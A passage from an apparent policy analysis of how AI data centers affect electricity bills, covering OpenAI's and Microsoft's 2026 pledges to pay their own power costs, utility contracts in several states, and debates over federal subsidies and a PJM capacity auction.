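In early April, about three weeks before the tariff decision, We Energies had asked for higher rates. It projected an increase of 9.2 percent over two years, partly to pay for new generation for data centers. Households faced the largest increase, 15.2 percent over the two years, while commercial customers would have paid around 10 percent more.

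On 5 November the commission allowed increases of 3.9 percent in 2027 and 3.5 percent in 2028, instead of the 4.6 and 4.5 percent that We Energies had requested. The parent company estimates that a typical household's monthly bill will rise by $7 to $8 in 2027 and by another $6 to $7 in 2028 (The Daily News, *Wisconsin regulators approve lower rate hikes for We Energies and WPS*, 2026). Together, the increases would add $13 to $15 to the monthly bill by 2028.

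Bills can rise without data centers shifting costs to households. The commission's cuts concerned retired coal plants, cost overruns on a solar and battery project, and the utility's profit, none of which data centers obviously caused. Nieto said Wisconsin's electric bills had already risen 24.6 percent since 2020, before either campus was running near full size. The new reports should make it easier to separate data center costs from other costs in later rate cases, especially once Port Washington opens and more of the transmission lines are in service.

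## OpenAI's pledge of 20 January

The Port Washington campus is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025. They planned to spend $500 billion, and OpenAI's target is 10 GW of data centers in the United States by 2029. By January 2026 OpenAI had plans for more than half of that capacity, but only one campus, in Abilene, Texas, was even partly running, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Pledges To Foot Bill For Generating New Power*.

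Stargate began as a joint venture, but Bisnow notes that the partners now use the name for many separate deals that give OpenAI computing capacity. In most of these deals, another company builds the campus, and that company or Oracle often deals with the utility. OpenAI's promise on 20 January 2026 that Stargate would not raise electricity prices was therefore largely a promise about what its partners would do.

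### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said in *Stargate Community* (2026) that every Stargate site would have its own plan, shaped by local concerns. Each plan would commit OpenAI to "paying our own way on energy", so that its operations do not increase residents' electricity prices. Depending on the region, OpenAI might pay the full cost of a site's own power supply and storage, or pay for new plants and transmission lines on the public grid.

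OpenAI said a site plan could include funding the additional generation and grid upgrades that its data centers require, planning openly with utilities and regulators, and working out ways to cut its electricity use when the grid is strained. These were examples, so a plan could leave one out without breaking the pledge.

OpenAI's pledge came a week after Microsoft's and makes almost the same promise to residents. The table compares the two pledges on the four costs that a data center can cause.

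| Cost | Microsoft, 13 January | OpenAI, 20 January |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | Will ask for rates that cover it | Will pay |
| New plants and lines | Will ask for rates that cover them, and pay for lines and substations | Will fund the additional generation and upgrades it requires |
| Higher market prices | Only in the general promise | Only in the general promise, though new supply and flexible use would help |
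| Stranded costs | Will contract in advance, with no exit terms | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's wording on power plants and lines is better for households than Microsoft's later phrase, "our share of infrastructure costs". OpenAI wrote of the "incremental generation and grid upgrades our load requires", which means the full cost a data center adds rather than an average share.

Microsoft was clearer about who would act, while OpenAI mostly described what its partners were already doing. In Wisconsin, for example, OpenAI cited the rate that the state commission later made stricter. But OpenAI's promise covers all Stargate sites, including those it rents, while Microsoft's excludes rented sites. OpenAI also noted that Microsoft's commitments apply to the campuses Microsoft builds for OpenAI.

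Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) reported that many details of both plans were still unclear. OpenAI gave no amounts, no dates for the site plans, and no way for residents to complain if their bills rose anyway.

### Cutting use when the grid is strained

The most valuable part of OpenAI's pledge may be flexible use, which Microsoft's four steps on electricity did not include. A utility needs enough power plants for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and some of those plants sit idle the rest of the time. If a data center agrees to use less electricity during peak hours, the utility can build fewer plants.

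Suppose the data center in the invented example, which needs 1,000 MW of new capacity at $200 per kW a year, agrees to give up 300 MW whenever the utility asks. The utility needs only 700 MW, and the yearly cost falls from $200 million to $140 million. If the data center pays for its own plants, it saves the $60 million. Other customers still benefit, because they would be left paying for less equipment if the data center closed. In a region with a capacity auction, the lower peak can also reduce everyone's price, as long as the grid operator trusts the arrangement enough to lower its forecast.

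Data center companies used to resist power cuts. According to Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, OpenAI's head of energy policy, John McCarrick, recalled a meeting about a year earlier at which another large company was still defending "the five nines". That standard requires a data center to be available 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. McCarrick did not think anyone defended it anymore.

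OpenAI's largest commitment of this kind is in Effingham County, Georgia, where it is planning a campus that needs 3,200 MW. Under a 25-year contract, Georgia Power can reduce the supply by as much as 1,000 MW when demand is high. If the utility made the full cut for 50 hours a year, the campus would lose about 0.2 percent of its annual electricity, which seems a small loss for needing almost a third less capacity at the peak. By comparison, Google had signed agreements for 1 GW of such reductions across several utilities by March 2026, according to *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026).

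The number of plants this replaces depends on how long the cuts can last. A data center that can cut its use for four hours helps on a hot afternoon, but much less in a three-day cold spell. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI launched the Grid Protectors Program to extend the Georgia approach to other campuses. It told Geman that it would agree with each utility on how much it can cut, how fast and for how long, and would announce the details as it settled them.

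The program covers only campuses that OpenAI develops directly, which excludes most of the sites in the January pledge. Flexible use also does little to reduce energy costs outside the peak, because the data center still runs for most of the year and power plants have to supply it.

### Saline Township, Michigan

The contracts for the campus in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, are much more detailed than the pledge. Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Related Digital announced the project in October 2025. The utility, DTE Electric, then asked the state commission to approve two contracts with Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary, to supply 1,383 MW and build battery storage. The commission approved them with conditions on 18 December, a month before OpenAI cited the project as an example of paying its own way.

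The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025) sets out the main terms of the supply contract. It lasts at least 19 years, compared with five under DTE's ordinary rate for large customers. Green Chile must pay for at least 80 percent of its contracted power, about 1,106 MW, even if it uses less. The minimum under the ordinary rate is 50 to 60 percent. If the data center closes early, Green Chile owes up to ten years of minimum payments.

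These are strong protections against stranded costs. AEP Ohio's exit fee covers only three years of minimum charges, and Wisconsin's minimum contract is four years shorter than this one. A customer that left after five years would still have 14 years remaining but owe for at most ten of them. The commission made DTE responsible for any cost of serving the data center that it cannot recover from Green Chile.

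The contracts also require collateral. The commission's chair, Dan Scripps, said the contracts do not "assume the customer will stay financially solvent", according to Energy Connects' *Oracle and OpenAI Win Michigan Approval to Power New Data Center* (2025). The precaution proved sensible when S&P cut the rating of Green Chile's parent, Oracle, to the lowest investment grade seven months later. But the amount of collateral is not public.

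### Batteries and existing power plants

OpenAI wrote in January that DTE would supply the campus using "existing resources" and new battery storage that the project pays for. DTE will not build new power plants for the campus at first. It will own 1,383 MW of storage, which matches the data center's contracted demand. Green Chile will pay for the storage over 15 years and receive any wholesale market revenue from the batteries.

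Batteries can cover much of the need for capacity, because they charge when demand is low and discharge at the peak. But they generate no electricity and lose a little of it each time they charge. A campus running at full power would use about 33,000 megawatt-hours a day, all of it from plants in Michigan or elsewhere in the Midwestern market. Those plants would have to run more, which could raise energy prices for other buyers. The commission told DTE to show in its next long-term plan what resources it would need with and without the data center, so the cost of supplying it over 19 years was still partly unknown when the commission approved the contracts.

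DTE expects other customers to gain about $300 million overall because Green Chile will share the system's fixed costs. The figure may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it because DTE redacted much of the contracts.

The commission also required DTE to cut the data center's supply before anyone else's if a shortage forces it to cut off customers. In Georgia, by contrast, the utility can plan around the flexible use and build less. Michigan has not had to cut off customers for lack of generation since the Midwestern market began, so the rule may never be used.

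### The attorney general's challenge

Michigan law lets the commission approve a contract without a full hearing if the contract will not raise other customers' rates. In a full hearing, known as a contested case, other parties can examine the evidence and question witnesses. The parties disagreed about whether the contracts would raise rates, and the commission had to decide that question before it could skip the hearing where they would have argued it.

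The commission said that it often approves contracts with a single customer this way, including recent ones with Ford and the University of Michigan. Those customers almost certainly use far less than 1,383 MW. Scripps said that the commission had reviewed all the redacted material, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The environmental group ELPC objected that a staff review of an unredacted file could not replace a public review.

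Dana Nessel, Michigan's attorney general, asked the commission in January 2026 to rehear the case and in February to reopen it. Her main argument was about a statement the commission had ordered DTE to make, that Green Chile's payments would cover the cost of serving it so that other customers would pay none of it. DTE wrote instead, on 15 January, that the "aggregate revenues" from the data center would cover the cost. Nessel argued in Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Motion to Reopen ‘Conditional Approval’ of DTE Data Center* (2026) that this would let DTE charge other customers in the early years as long as total revenues covered the cost after 19 years.

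Suppose, for example, that the data center costs $200 million a year to serve, and pays $150 million a year for the first five years and $225 million a year for the next 14. Over the whole contract it pays $3.9 billion toward a cost of $3.8 billion, so its aggregate revenues cover the cost. But other customers would have covered a shortfall of $50 million a year for the first five years, and those who moved away or died before the data center made it up would never get their money back.

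The commission unanimously rejected both requests on 27 March. It found that DTE's wording "does not change or somehow endanger the cost allocations" in the approval, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General’s Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026). The commission also refused a full hearing on six contracts for the batteries. Nessel called the process secretive and rushed, and said her office would explore its remaining options.

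The commission can still act on its own reading, since it sets DTE's rates and can refuse in any given year to let the utility charge other customers for the data center. The redactions are a more lasting problem, because consumer advocates will have trouble arguing in rate cases that a cost belongs to Green Chile if they cannot see what Green Chile agreed to pay. Nessel pressed the point again in October, when she asked the commission to reconsider DTE's next large deal, for a 1 GW Google data center near Detroit, according to Law360's *Mich. AG Challenges Google Data Center Power Deal Approval*.

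### Milam County and the switch to gas in Texas

SB Energy, an energy developer that belongs to SoftBank, will build and operate a 1.2 GW data center campus in Milam County, Texas, and lease it to OpenAI. On 9 January OpenAI (2026) announced that it and SoftBank were each investing $500 million in SB Energy, and that the partners planned new generation to supply the site and "protect Texas ratepayers". pv magazine USA (2026) reported that the new supply will be solar power with battery storage.

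OpenAI said in the pledge that this supply would provide "the majority" of the campus's power, but neither the pledge nor the announcement said how large the supply would be. A majority of the campus's 1.2 GW would be more than 0.6 GW on average. If solar panels there average a quarter of their maximum output over the year, SB Energy would need more than 2.4 GW of panels. The company already runs 900 MW of capacity in the county, but this does not count as new supply for OpenAI because it opened in 2024 and Google buys solar power from it for data centers elsewhere in Texas.

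The campus would buy the rest of its power from the Texas grid, probably most often on winter nights, when solar panels produce nothing and the batteries may run out. Power can also be expensive for other customers at those times, so the plan would cover most of the campus's energy use but not necessarily offset most of its effect on market prices. SB Energy's *Our Approach* describes the data center as under construction. Neither SB Energy nor OpenAI gives an opening date there for the new solar plants.

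OpenAI's supply plan has changed more visibly at another Texas campus, which Vantage is building in Shackelford County. On 19 November 2026 the power company VoltaGrid received a state permit for 620 gas engines on the site, with 2,582 MW of capacity. Its earlier permit, for 709 MW, would have covered less than half of what the campus needs, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026).

This is close to Trump's idea of companies building their own power plants. But like Microsoft's gas plant in Pecos, the engines could still affect the price of fuel. Texas has now permitted about 26 GW of on-site gas power for data centers, by Thomas's count. If developers build most of it, gas may become more expensive, which may also raise the price of electricity.

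### New plans for Georgia and Ohio

In January, OpenAI promised a plan for every site, but the specific commitments it later published were for two newer projects, in Georgia and Ohio. By December 2026, it had apparently not published separate plans for the campuses it had used as examples, in Michigan, Wisconsin and Milam County.

OpenAI made the Georgia commitments first, in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (July 2026). The company wrote that the project would not raise residents' rates and that it would pay the full cost of the infrastructure and service it needs. It also promised an annual public audit by an independent firm, which partly answers the complaint that nobody could check the January pledge. The audit will be most useful if the firm also examines Georgia Power's costs, since OpenAI's own accounts cannot show whether other customers paid too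 much.

OpenAI was too confident when it wrote that under Georgia's rules the costs "cannot be passed on to existing ratepayers." In August the environmental group NRDC (2026) opposed the contract, citing an expert witness, John Wilson, who had testified that the rules could protect customers "if diligently implemented by Georgia Power". Wilson warned that the rules leave the utility a lot of discretion. The state commission approved the contract that month.

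Georgia Power expects new large customers to save other customers about $950 million a year from 2029 to 2031, according to tED magazine. The estimate covers all the utility's new large customers, not only OpenAI, and depends on how much revenue they bring in. Georgia Power will deliver OpenAI's 3,200 MW in phases between 2028 and 2032. Much of the benefit from this campus would therefore come late in that period or after it.

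OpenAI has agreed to take about 8 GW of computing capacity at an even larger project in Pike County, Ohio, under a 20-year lease. SB Energy will own and operate the site and pay for all the grid upgrades and new transmission lines the site needs. OpenAI starts paying only when finished capacity is available, so SB Energy and its lenders carry much of the risk if construction stops halfway.

OpenAI's promise is specific about power lines but less so about market prices. The first 800 MW should arrive in 2028, largely through existing equipment of the utility AEP, whose Ohio territory is in the PJM electricity market. Later phases need new power plants, some of them gas-fired. If the data center opens before the new plants do, it will add to demand in a market already short of capacity.

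### The November compact

On 5 November OpenAI added nationwide commitments, which it called the National Community Compact. The most important one for ratepayers concerns stranded costs. Before major spending begins, OpenAI will provide financial assurances that protect other customers if it delays, shrinks or cancels a project, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). It also asked state commissions to require similar protection from all large customers, which would make the promise enforceable. The value of an assurance depends on its size and form, as Oracle's dispute over $7 billion in Wisconsin showed, and OpenAI has yet to settle either for most sites.

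OpenAI published the compact two days after voters in ten states voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote, "Voters made their concerns about data centers clear". The company said it had been working on the commitments before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*). This is plausible because many of them resemble its promises in Georgia in July.

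OpenAI also began calling its data centers "compute campuses", which got more attention than the financial assurances. *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026) quotes the brand strategist Allen Adamson: "You can’t rename your way out of a problem." An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the goal was lasting local jobs and development, with communities having a say in how the company builds.

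The compact is stronger than the January pledge but applies to fewer places, because it covers only future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates. It does not cover Saline Township, Port Washington, Milam County or Pike County. SB Energy will own the Pike County campus, though OpenAI has promised a separate compact for Ohio. OpenAI wrote in July that it was still working out the financing and operating model even in Georgia. The compact will matter more if OpenAI builds more of its own campuses, as Geman reports it is starting to do.

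OpenAI also promised to publish each campus's electricity use and not to require public officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. It made an exception for "competitively sensitive information", a term broad enough to cover the prices and collateral that DTE blacked out in Michigan.

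## The charge that Microsoft and OpenAI want subsidies

On 13 January 2026, the day Microsoft announced its pledge, the financial blog ZeroHedge warned readers not to mistake the pledge for generosity. Its headline began much like that of Harney's Bloomberg report on Trump's post, but ZeroHedge added "Microsoft Joins OpenAI Subsidy Demand". If the charge is right, households could avoid higher electricity bills and still pay for AI through their taxes. OpenAI had asked for federal help several times in writing, but ZeroHedge's case against Microsoft rests on a remark about China.

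### Smith's remark about China

Awesome Capital's *Trump* (2026), a repost of the article, contains the whole argument. ZeroHedge summarized Microsoft's promises and quoted Smith's view that asking the public to pay for AI's electricity would be unfair. It added that Smith had just told the *Financial Times* that state subsidies let Chinese AI companies "basically undercut American companies based on price." ZeroHedge's "translation" was that the United States "has to subsidize its own AI companies", including Microsoft, if it wants to beat China. It then described Microsoft and OpenAI as begging for subsidies and, eventually, bailouts.

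Smith's words don't support that translation. A company with subsidized rivals may want matching subsidies from its own government, but it may instead want trade restrictions or help selling abroad. ZeroHedge itself mentioned one alternative when it wrote that American companies hoped the government would eliminate their Chinese competition.

Smith did ask for public money in the interview. According to heise online's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets*, he urged international development banks, which governments fund, to invest so that China could not extend its lead among AI users in poorer countries. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap AI models, had 18 percent of the market in Ethiopia and 17 percent in Zimbabwe. Microsoft might well gain customers from the banks' investments, but they would not pay for its American data centers or their electricity.

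According to the same report, Smith explicitly does not want public funds for American AI companies. This seems to be based on an early 2025 Microsoft blog post in which he asked Washington for light regulation and pragmatic export controls, so he could have changed his mind by 2026. In February 2026 he told CNBC that American companies should "worry a little bit" about Chinese subsidies, and Invezz (2026) summarized him as urging US government support against subsidized rivals. These remarks are the best evidence for ZeroHedge's reading, but they came a month after its article, and "support" could mean diplomacy or export finance as easily as payments to Microsoft.

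Smith compared the situation to telecommunications, where the state-backed Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE had disrupted the world market. TechRadar reported that China's support for AI includes a national fund and energy vouchers that lower companies' operating costs. Microsoft would break its pledge if it accepted similar vouchers from the US government, because the public would be paying part of its electricity bill. Nothing in the coverage of either interview suggests that Smith asked for such vouchers.

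### OpenAI's requests to Washington

OpenAI began asking for federal help in March 2025, ten months before its pledge. The White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, and OpenAI wrote that it supported "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" to help finance AI infrastructure, along with government guarantees and government purchases of computing power. It argued that data centers are expensive to build, especially for newcomers competing with well-funded established companies. Microsoft, as one of those established companies, had less need for such help.

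In September 2025, OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* called for wider US loan guarantees so that AI companies could "confidently purchase US-made chips at scale". OpenAI argued that chip factories need assured buyers, and that the guarantees would also lower AI companies' financing costs.

With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. Suppose a company wants to buy $10 billion of chips. Without a guarantee, a bank might lend it $6 billion at 9 percent interest, which costs $540 million a year. With a guarantee, the bank might lend $8 billion at 6 percent, which costs $480 million a year. The company borrows $2 billion more and pays $60 million less in interest a year, and the government spends nothing unless the company defaults. If the company fails before repaying any of the loan, and the used chips sell for $3 billion, taxpayers lose $5 billion.

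OpenAI made its largest request on 27 October, in a letter from Chris Lehane to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane (2025) asked the administration to work with Congress to widen the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit. Congress created this tax credit in the CHIPS Act of 2022 to bring semiconductor manufacturing back to the United States, and it returns 35 percent of what a company invests in a chip factory. Lehane wanted it to also cover AI data centers, AI server production, and grid components such as transformers and the special steel used in them.

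SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that OpenAI would be among the largest beneficiaries, since it planned $500 billion of data centers. If all of that spending qualified, the credit would be worth $175 billion. The real figure would probably be lower, because Congress could exclude some equipment or cap the total. OpenAI's partners own many of the buildings, so they might claim the credit and pass some of it on to OpenAI through lower rents.

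Microsoft would also gain, although it did not sign the letter. According to heise online, it invested about $80 billion in AI data centers in fiscal 2025, more than half of it in the United States. A 35 percent credit on $40 billion would be worth $14 billion for one year's construction.

Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, including makers of transformers and other grid equipment. He wrote that companies often waited more than two years for critical equipment, and that China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51 GW. Of the letter's requests, this one has the best case for public money. If new factories made transformers cheaper and quicker to get, utilities would save money on equipment for all their customers. A credit for data centers is harder to justify on those grounds, because companies were already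 building them as fast as they could get power.

Andrew Leahey, a Drexel University law professor and Bloomberg Tax columnist, attacked the request in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025). He objected that the public would be paying for speculative infrastructure that mostly serves OpenAI's profits, on top of the state and local tax breaks data centers already get. He did not oppose all public support, but he wanted Congress to attach conditions, such as repayment if promised jobs do not appear and full disclosure of every state and local tax deal the company already has. The letter offered no such conditions for the data center credit, though it described training programs and grid improvements that OpenAI planned anyway.

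### The "backstop" remark

The letter drew little attention until OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at a *Wall Street Journal* conference on 5 November. She was talking about how to finance chips, according to a transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop” or “guarantee”* (2025). She hoped for help from banks, private investors and perhaps the government, whose part she described as "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She explained that this would lower the cost of borrowing and let a company borrow more against the same chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly."

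Critics took this to mean that OpenAI expected taxpayers to rescue it. The company had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, while its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. Hours later Friar wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", and that she meant the private sector and the government must both play their part in building industrial capacity. ITPro, which quoted her post, argued that she had not been asking directly for a bailout. That is a fair reading, because a guarantee for new purchases is different from a rescue after a failure. But the critics' worry about taxpayers was also reasonable, because a guarantee commits the government to pay if the borrower fails.

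On 6 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" (CIOL, 2025). He said that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, and that if OpenAI failed, other companies would carry on. He suggested that governments could build and own computing centers for themselves and keep the profits. His one exception was loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States. OpenAI had discussed these with the government but had not formally applied for any financing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025).

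Altman's explanation does not fit OpenAI's September paper very well. The guarantees in that paper would help AI companies buy chips, as Friar described, while the guarantees in his post would help other companies build chip factories. Chips are a large part of an AI data center's cost, so guaranteeing them is not very different from guaranteeing the data center, though Altman could still draw that distinction.

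ZeroHedge's *Sam Altman Denies OpenAI Needs A Government Bailout* (2025) called Friar's remark a carefully planted test of public opinion before an eventual request for a bailout, but gave no evidence of such a plan. Friar was more likely repeating a position that OpenAI had published two months earlier.

On 7 November Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) drew attention to the October letter. ZeroHedge called the letter proof that Altman had lied, but Altman pointed out that OpenAI had posted it on its own blog. *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit* (Babu, 2025) reported that Altman repeated the request for a wider tax credit that day and called it "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI". He argued that rebuilding American industry, from chip factories to turbines and steel, would help everyone in the industry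 and others too.

A tax credit can cost taxpayers more than a loan guarantee. A guarantee may never cost the government anything, while a tax credit costs it money every time a company builds something that qualifies, whether or not the company succeeds. ZeroHedge was right that a company can refuse a bailout and still want a very large subsidy. It also asked what taxpayers would get in return, since the chipmaker Intel had given the government an ownership stake when it received federal support.

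David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had written on 6 November that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major developers of advanced models, so others would replace any that failed. According to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*, he added that the administration did want to make permits and power generation easier to get, "without increasing residential rates". Trump made households nearly the same promise about electricity rates two months later.

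Sacks had ruled out a rescue, but the administration could still support tax credits or loans. In a letter on 18 November, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate's banking committee, asked Sacks and Kratsios what help they planned for AI companies and whether the chip tax credit should cover them (Senate Banking Committee 2025). Ten weeks later Sacks had not replied, according to Warren (2026).

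### Four kinds of subsidy

Critics use "subsidy" for several kinds of help that different people pay for. The table lists each kind and shows what Microsoft and OpenAI had sought, received or given up.

| Kind of help | Who mainly pays | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax credits, loans and guarantees | Federal taxpayers | A $1 billion loan supports a nuclear plant that is to supply it | Sought a 35 percent credit and loan guarantees for chip purchases, but rejected guarantees for its data centers |
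| State and local tax exemptions | State and local taxpayers | Gave up new property tax cuts and still uses sales tax exemptions | Many of its sites are in states that routinely grant them |
| Electricity rates below cost | Other ratepayers | Gave them up in January | Gave them up in January |
| Help with permits | Mostly people near the sites | Sought it | Sought it |

Microsoft's clearest federal benefit is indirect. In November 2025, less than two weeks after Sacks ruled out a bailout, the government backed a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, is due to supply power to Microsoft from 2027. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, lists the loan among federal measures that help AI companies.

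Constellation Energy, the plant's owner, has to repay the $1 billion loan, so the subsidy is much smaller than that amount. If federal backing lowers the interest rate by two percentage points, for example, Constellation saves $20 million in a year when it owes the full amount. Taxpayers also carry the risk that Constellation cannot repay. Microsoft benefits from the lower rate only if its contract passes on the saving, but it also benefits if the loan helps the plant open. Other customers in PJM may benefit because the reactor adds to a tight supply, although Microsoft's data centers also add to demand there.

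The AI Now Institute calls such measures the start of a bailout, which it defines as support that prevents a company or industry from collapsing. The term seems wrong by that definition, because Microsoft was in no danger of collapse. A loan to restart a reactor is ordinary industrial policy, though it is still a subsidy.

A second federal benefit is a tax break. A law Congress passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of data center equipment in the year they buy it instead of over several years. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $1 billion of servers can cut that year's tax by $210 million. It would have received most of this saving later anyway, so the main benefit is getting the money sooner. Microsoft can use the deduction immediately, but OpenAI was losing money and had little tax to reduce.

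The summary of *AI First* (Yau, Haugen and colleagues, 2026) names Microsoft as one of three companies that together avoided $50 billion in federal taxes in 2025. But the paper's table of those companies lists Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, so the figure is not evidence about Microsoft.

Microsoft has given up more state and local support than OpenAI by promising not to seek property tax discounts, though it still defends sales tax exemptions. Leahey writes that data centers routinely get property tax cuts lasting decades in Texas, Nevada, Ohio and Wisconsin, where he says companies are building Stargate sites. He gives no amounts for OpenAI's projects. Where a partner owns the building, the partner would normally get the tax cut.

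Leahey also says that data centers in those states get discounted electricity rates that shift costs to other customers. Both companies promised in January to do without this kind of subsidy. Wisconsin's commission rejected the 75 percent option, which shows that the risk was real and that a commission can prevent the subsidy before a campus opens. Leahey wrote five months before that decision and did not name a specific rate, so his claim is better read as a warning about such deals than as evidence of what Stargate pays.

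OpenAI also has a selfish reason to pay for its own power lines. In its March 2025 proposals, it complained that transmission lines can take ten years or more, partly because the parties must first agree on which customers will pay. A company that offers to cover the cost removes one of the main disputes. OpenAI earns nothing from a finished data center without power, so saving a year or two may be worth more to it than a subsidized line.

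Both companies openly asked for faster permits. OpenAI supported the SPEED Act, a bipartisan bill that would shorten environmental reviews, and Lehane's letter asked for quicker decisions under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. OpenAI's response to the Department of Energy also proposed that the government invite companies to build AI infrastructure on federal land.

Critics such as Yau and colleagues value a federal order to speed up grid connections in the hundreds of billions of dollars, because each gigawatt that opens sooner can bring in $10 billion to $12 billion of revenue. But that estimate is based on the companies' revenue, not on any cost to the public. Issuing a permit earlier costs taxpayers almost nothing, though people nearby may breathe dirtier air if the government saves time by checking less.

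The AI Now Institute points out that Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits also told the commerce secretary to start an initiative to support qualifying projects with loans, grants, tax incentives or purchase agreements. The institute wants Congress to control that spending. Whether the order becomes a large subsidy depends on how much money the government provides and who receives it.

One of OpenAI's requests could raise household bills even though it involves no public money. In March and September 2025, OpenAI asked the government to give data centers priority for gas turbines, large transformers and other scarce equipment under the Defense Production Act, which lets federal officials put some orders ahead of others. Utilities need the same equipment to replace old parts and connect new homes. If data centers go first, utilities may wait longer or pay more, and their customers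 would cover the extra cost. OpenAI's other proposal, to help manufacturers produce more of the equipment, would reduce this competition, but new factories take time to build.

### Paying as a taxpayer instead of a ratepayer

Microsoft's and OpenAI's pledges were about electricity, so either company could keep its promise and still accept federal money for the rest of a data center. At the $200 per kW in the first section's invented example, new supply for all 10 GW of OpenAI's planned data centers would cost $2 billion a year. If OpenAI and its partners received the full $175 billion tax credit, it would cover that cost for more than 80 years. OpenAI could therefore pay every utility in full while the public paid far more through the tax credit than it would have paid through electricity bills.

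Poor families spend a larger share of their income on electricity than rich families do, and people with high incomes pay most of the federal income tax. Moving a given cost from electricity bills to the federal budget would therefore help many poorer households. The tax credit, however, would add to the federal budget a cost that the companies' own investors would otherwise bear.

OpenAI's requests for federal help with energy itself conflict more directly with the pledge. Its September paper supported using federal loan programs for new kinds of power plants linked to AI, and its October letter proposed federal loans to speed up transmission lines. If OpenAI used cheap federal loans to fund the power plants and grid upgrades it promised in January, ratepayers would be protected, but taxpayers would carry part of the risk. OpenAI would have to repay the loans, and other customers might also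 be able to use the new lines, but its claim to be "paying our own way" would be only partly true.

Warren questioned Altman about subsidies on 28 January, eight days after OpenAI's pledge. She noted that he had rejected guarantees for OpenAI but not help for the whole industry, which would benefit OpenAI substantially. She asked whether the company still stood by everything in the October letter, including tax credits for data centers, and whether it would share any gains from public support with taxpayers. She called tax credits and loan guarantees important tools, but objected to the prospect of taxpayers bearing the risk while executives and investors kept the profits.

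The best general reply to the charge is that the big technology companies can afford to pay. "They have no shortage of money," said Anurag Rana, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, who told Fortune (2026) in January that they had no problem funding the expansion. This is convincing for Microsoft, whose profits make a secret plan to live on subsidies unlikely, though profitable companies also take tax breaks when governments offer them. It is less convincing for OpenAI, which had a much stronger reason to want the government to make borrowing cheaper, because it lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Warren, and depended on investors and on its partners' borrowing.

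That financial weakness also matters to ratepayers. If OpenAI or one of its partners failed and the government kept to Sacks's refusal of a bailout, only the contract's exit fees and collateral would protect other customers from the stranded costs. This makes Wisconsin's demand for $7 billion from Oracle look more reasonable, since the policy of no bailouts for AI companies is fair to electricity customers only if the companies have put up enough money beforehand.

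By June 2026 the debate in Washington had moved from subsidies for AI companies to public ownership of them. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill that would give the government a half stake in each of the leading ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, who had left the White House, opposed the bill but admitted that the idea appealed even to conservatives, and that Trump hinted he liked public stakes. A stake could give taxpayers the share of the profits that ZeroHedge and Warren had asked about. It would also give the government a financial interest in the companies whose electricity costs Trump had promised to keep off household bills.

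## The plan to make technology companies fund power plants in PJM

The two pledges and the Wisconsin rate dealt mainly with the plants and lines that particular campuses need, and largely left out the rise in regional market prices. On 16 January 2026, four days after Trump's post, his administration turned to those prices. It wanted PJM to buy capacity from new power plants and charge data centers for it.

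### The Statement of Principles

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who lead the White House's National Energy Dominance Council, signed a Statement of Principles with the governors of all 13 PJM states. They asked PJM to hold a one-time "backstop auction" for capacity, separate from its regular auctions, by September 2026. Regular auctions set the price for one year, but this one would guarantee the new plants 15 years of revenue. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026) put the value of those plants at more than $15 billion. Data centers would pay for them, except those that had bought their own new capacity or agreed to cut their power use during shortages.

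The signatories also asked PJM to keep its temporary price cap for two more regular auctions. They wanted its demand forecast to count a data center only if the company had signed a contract, posted collateral or made some other firm commitment. They also wanted PJM to finish its studies of new plants' grid connections within 150 days.

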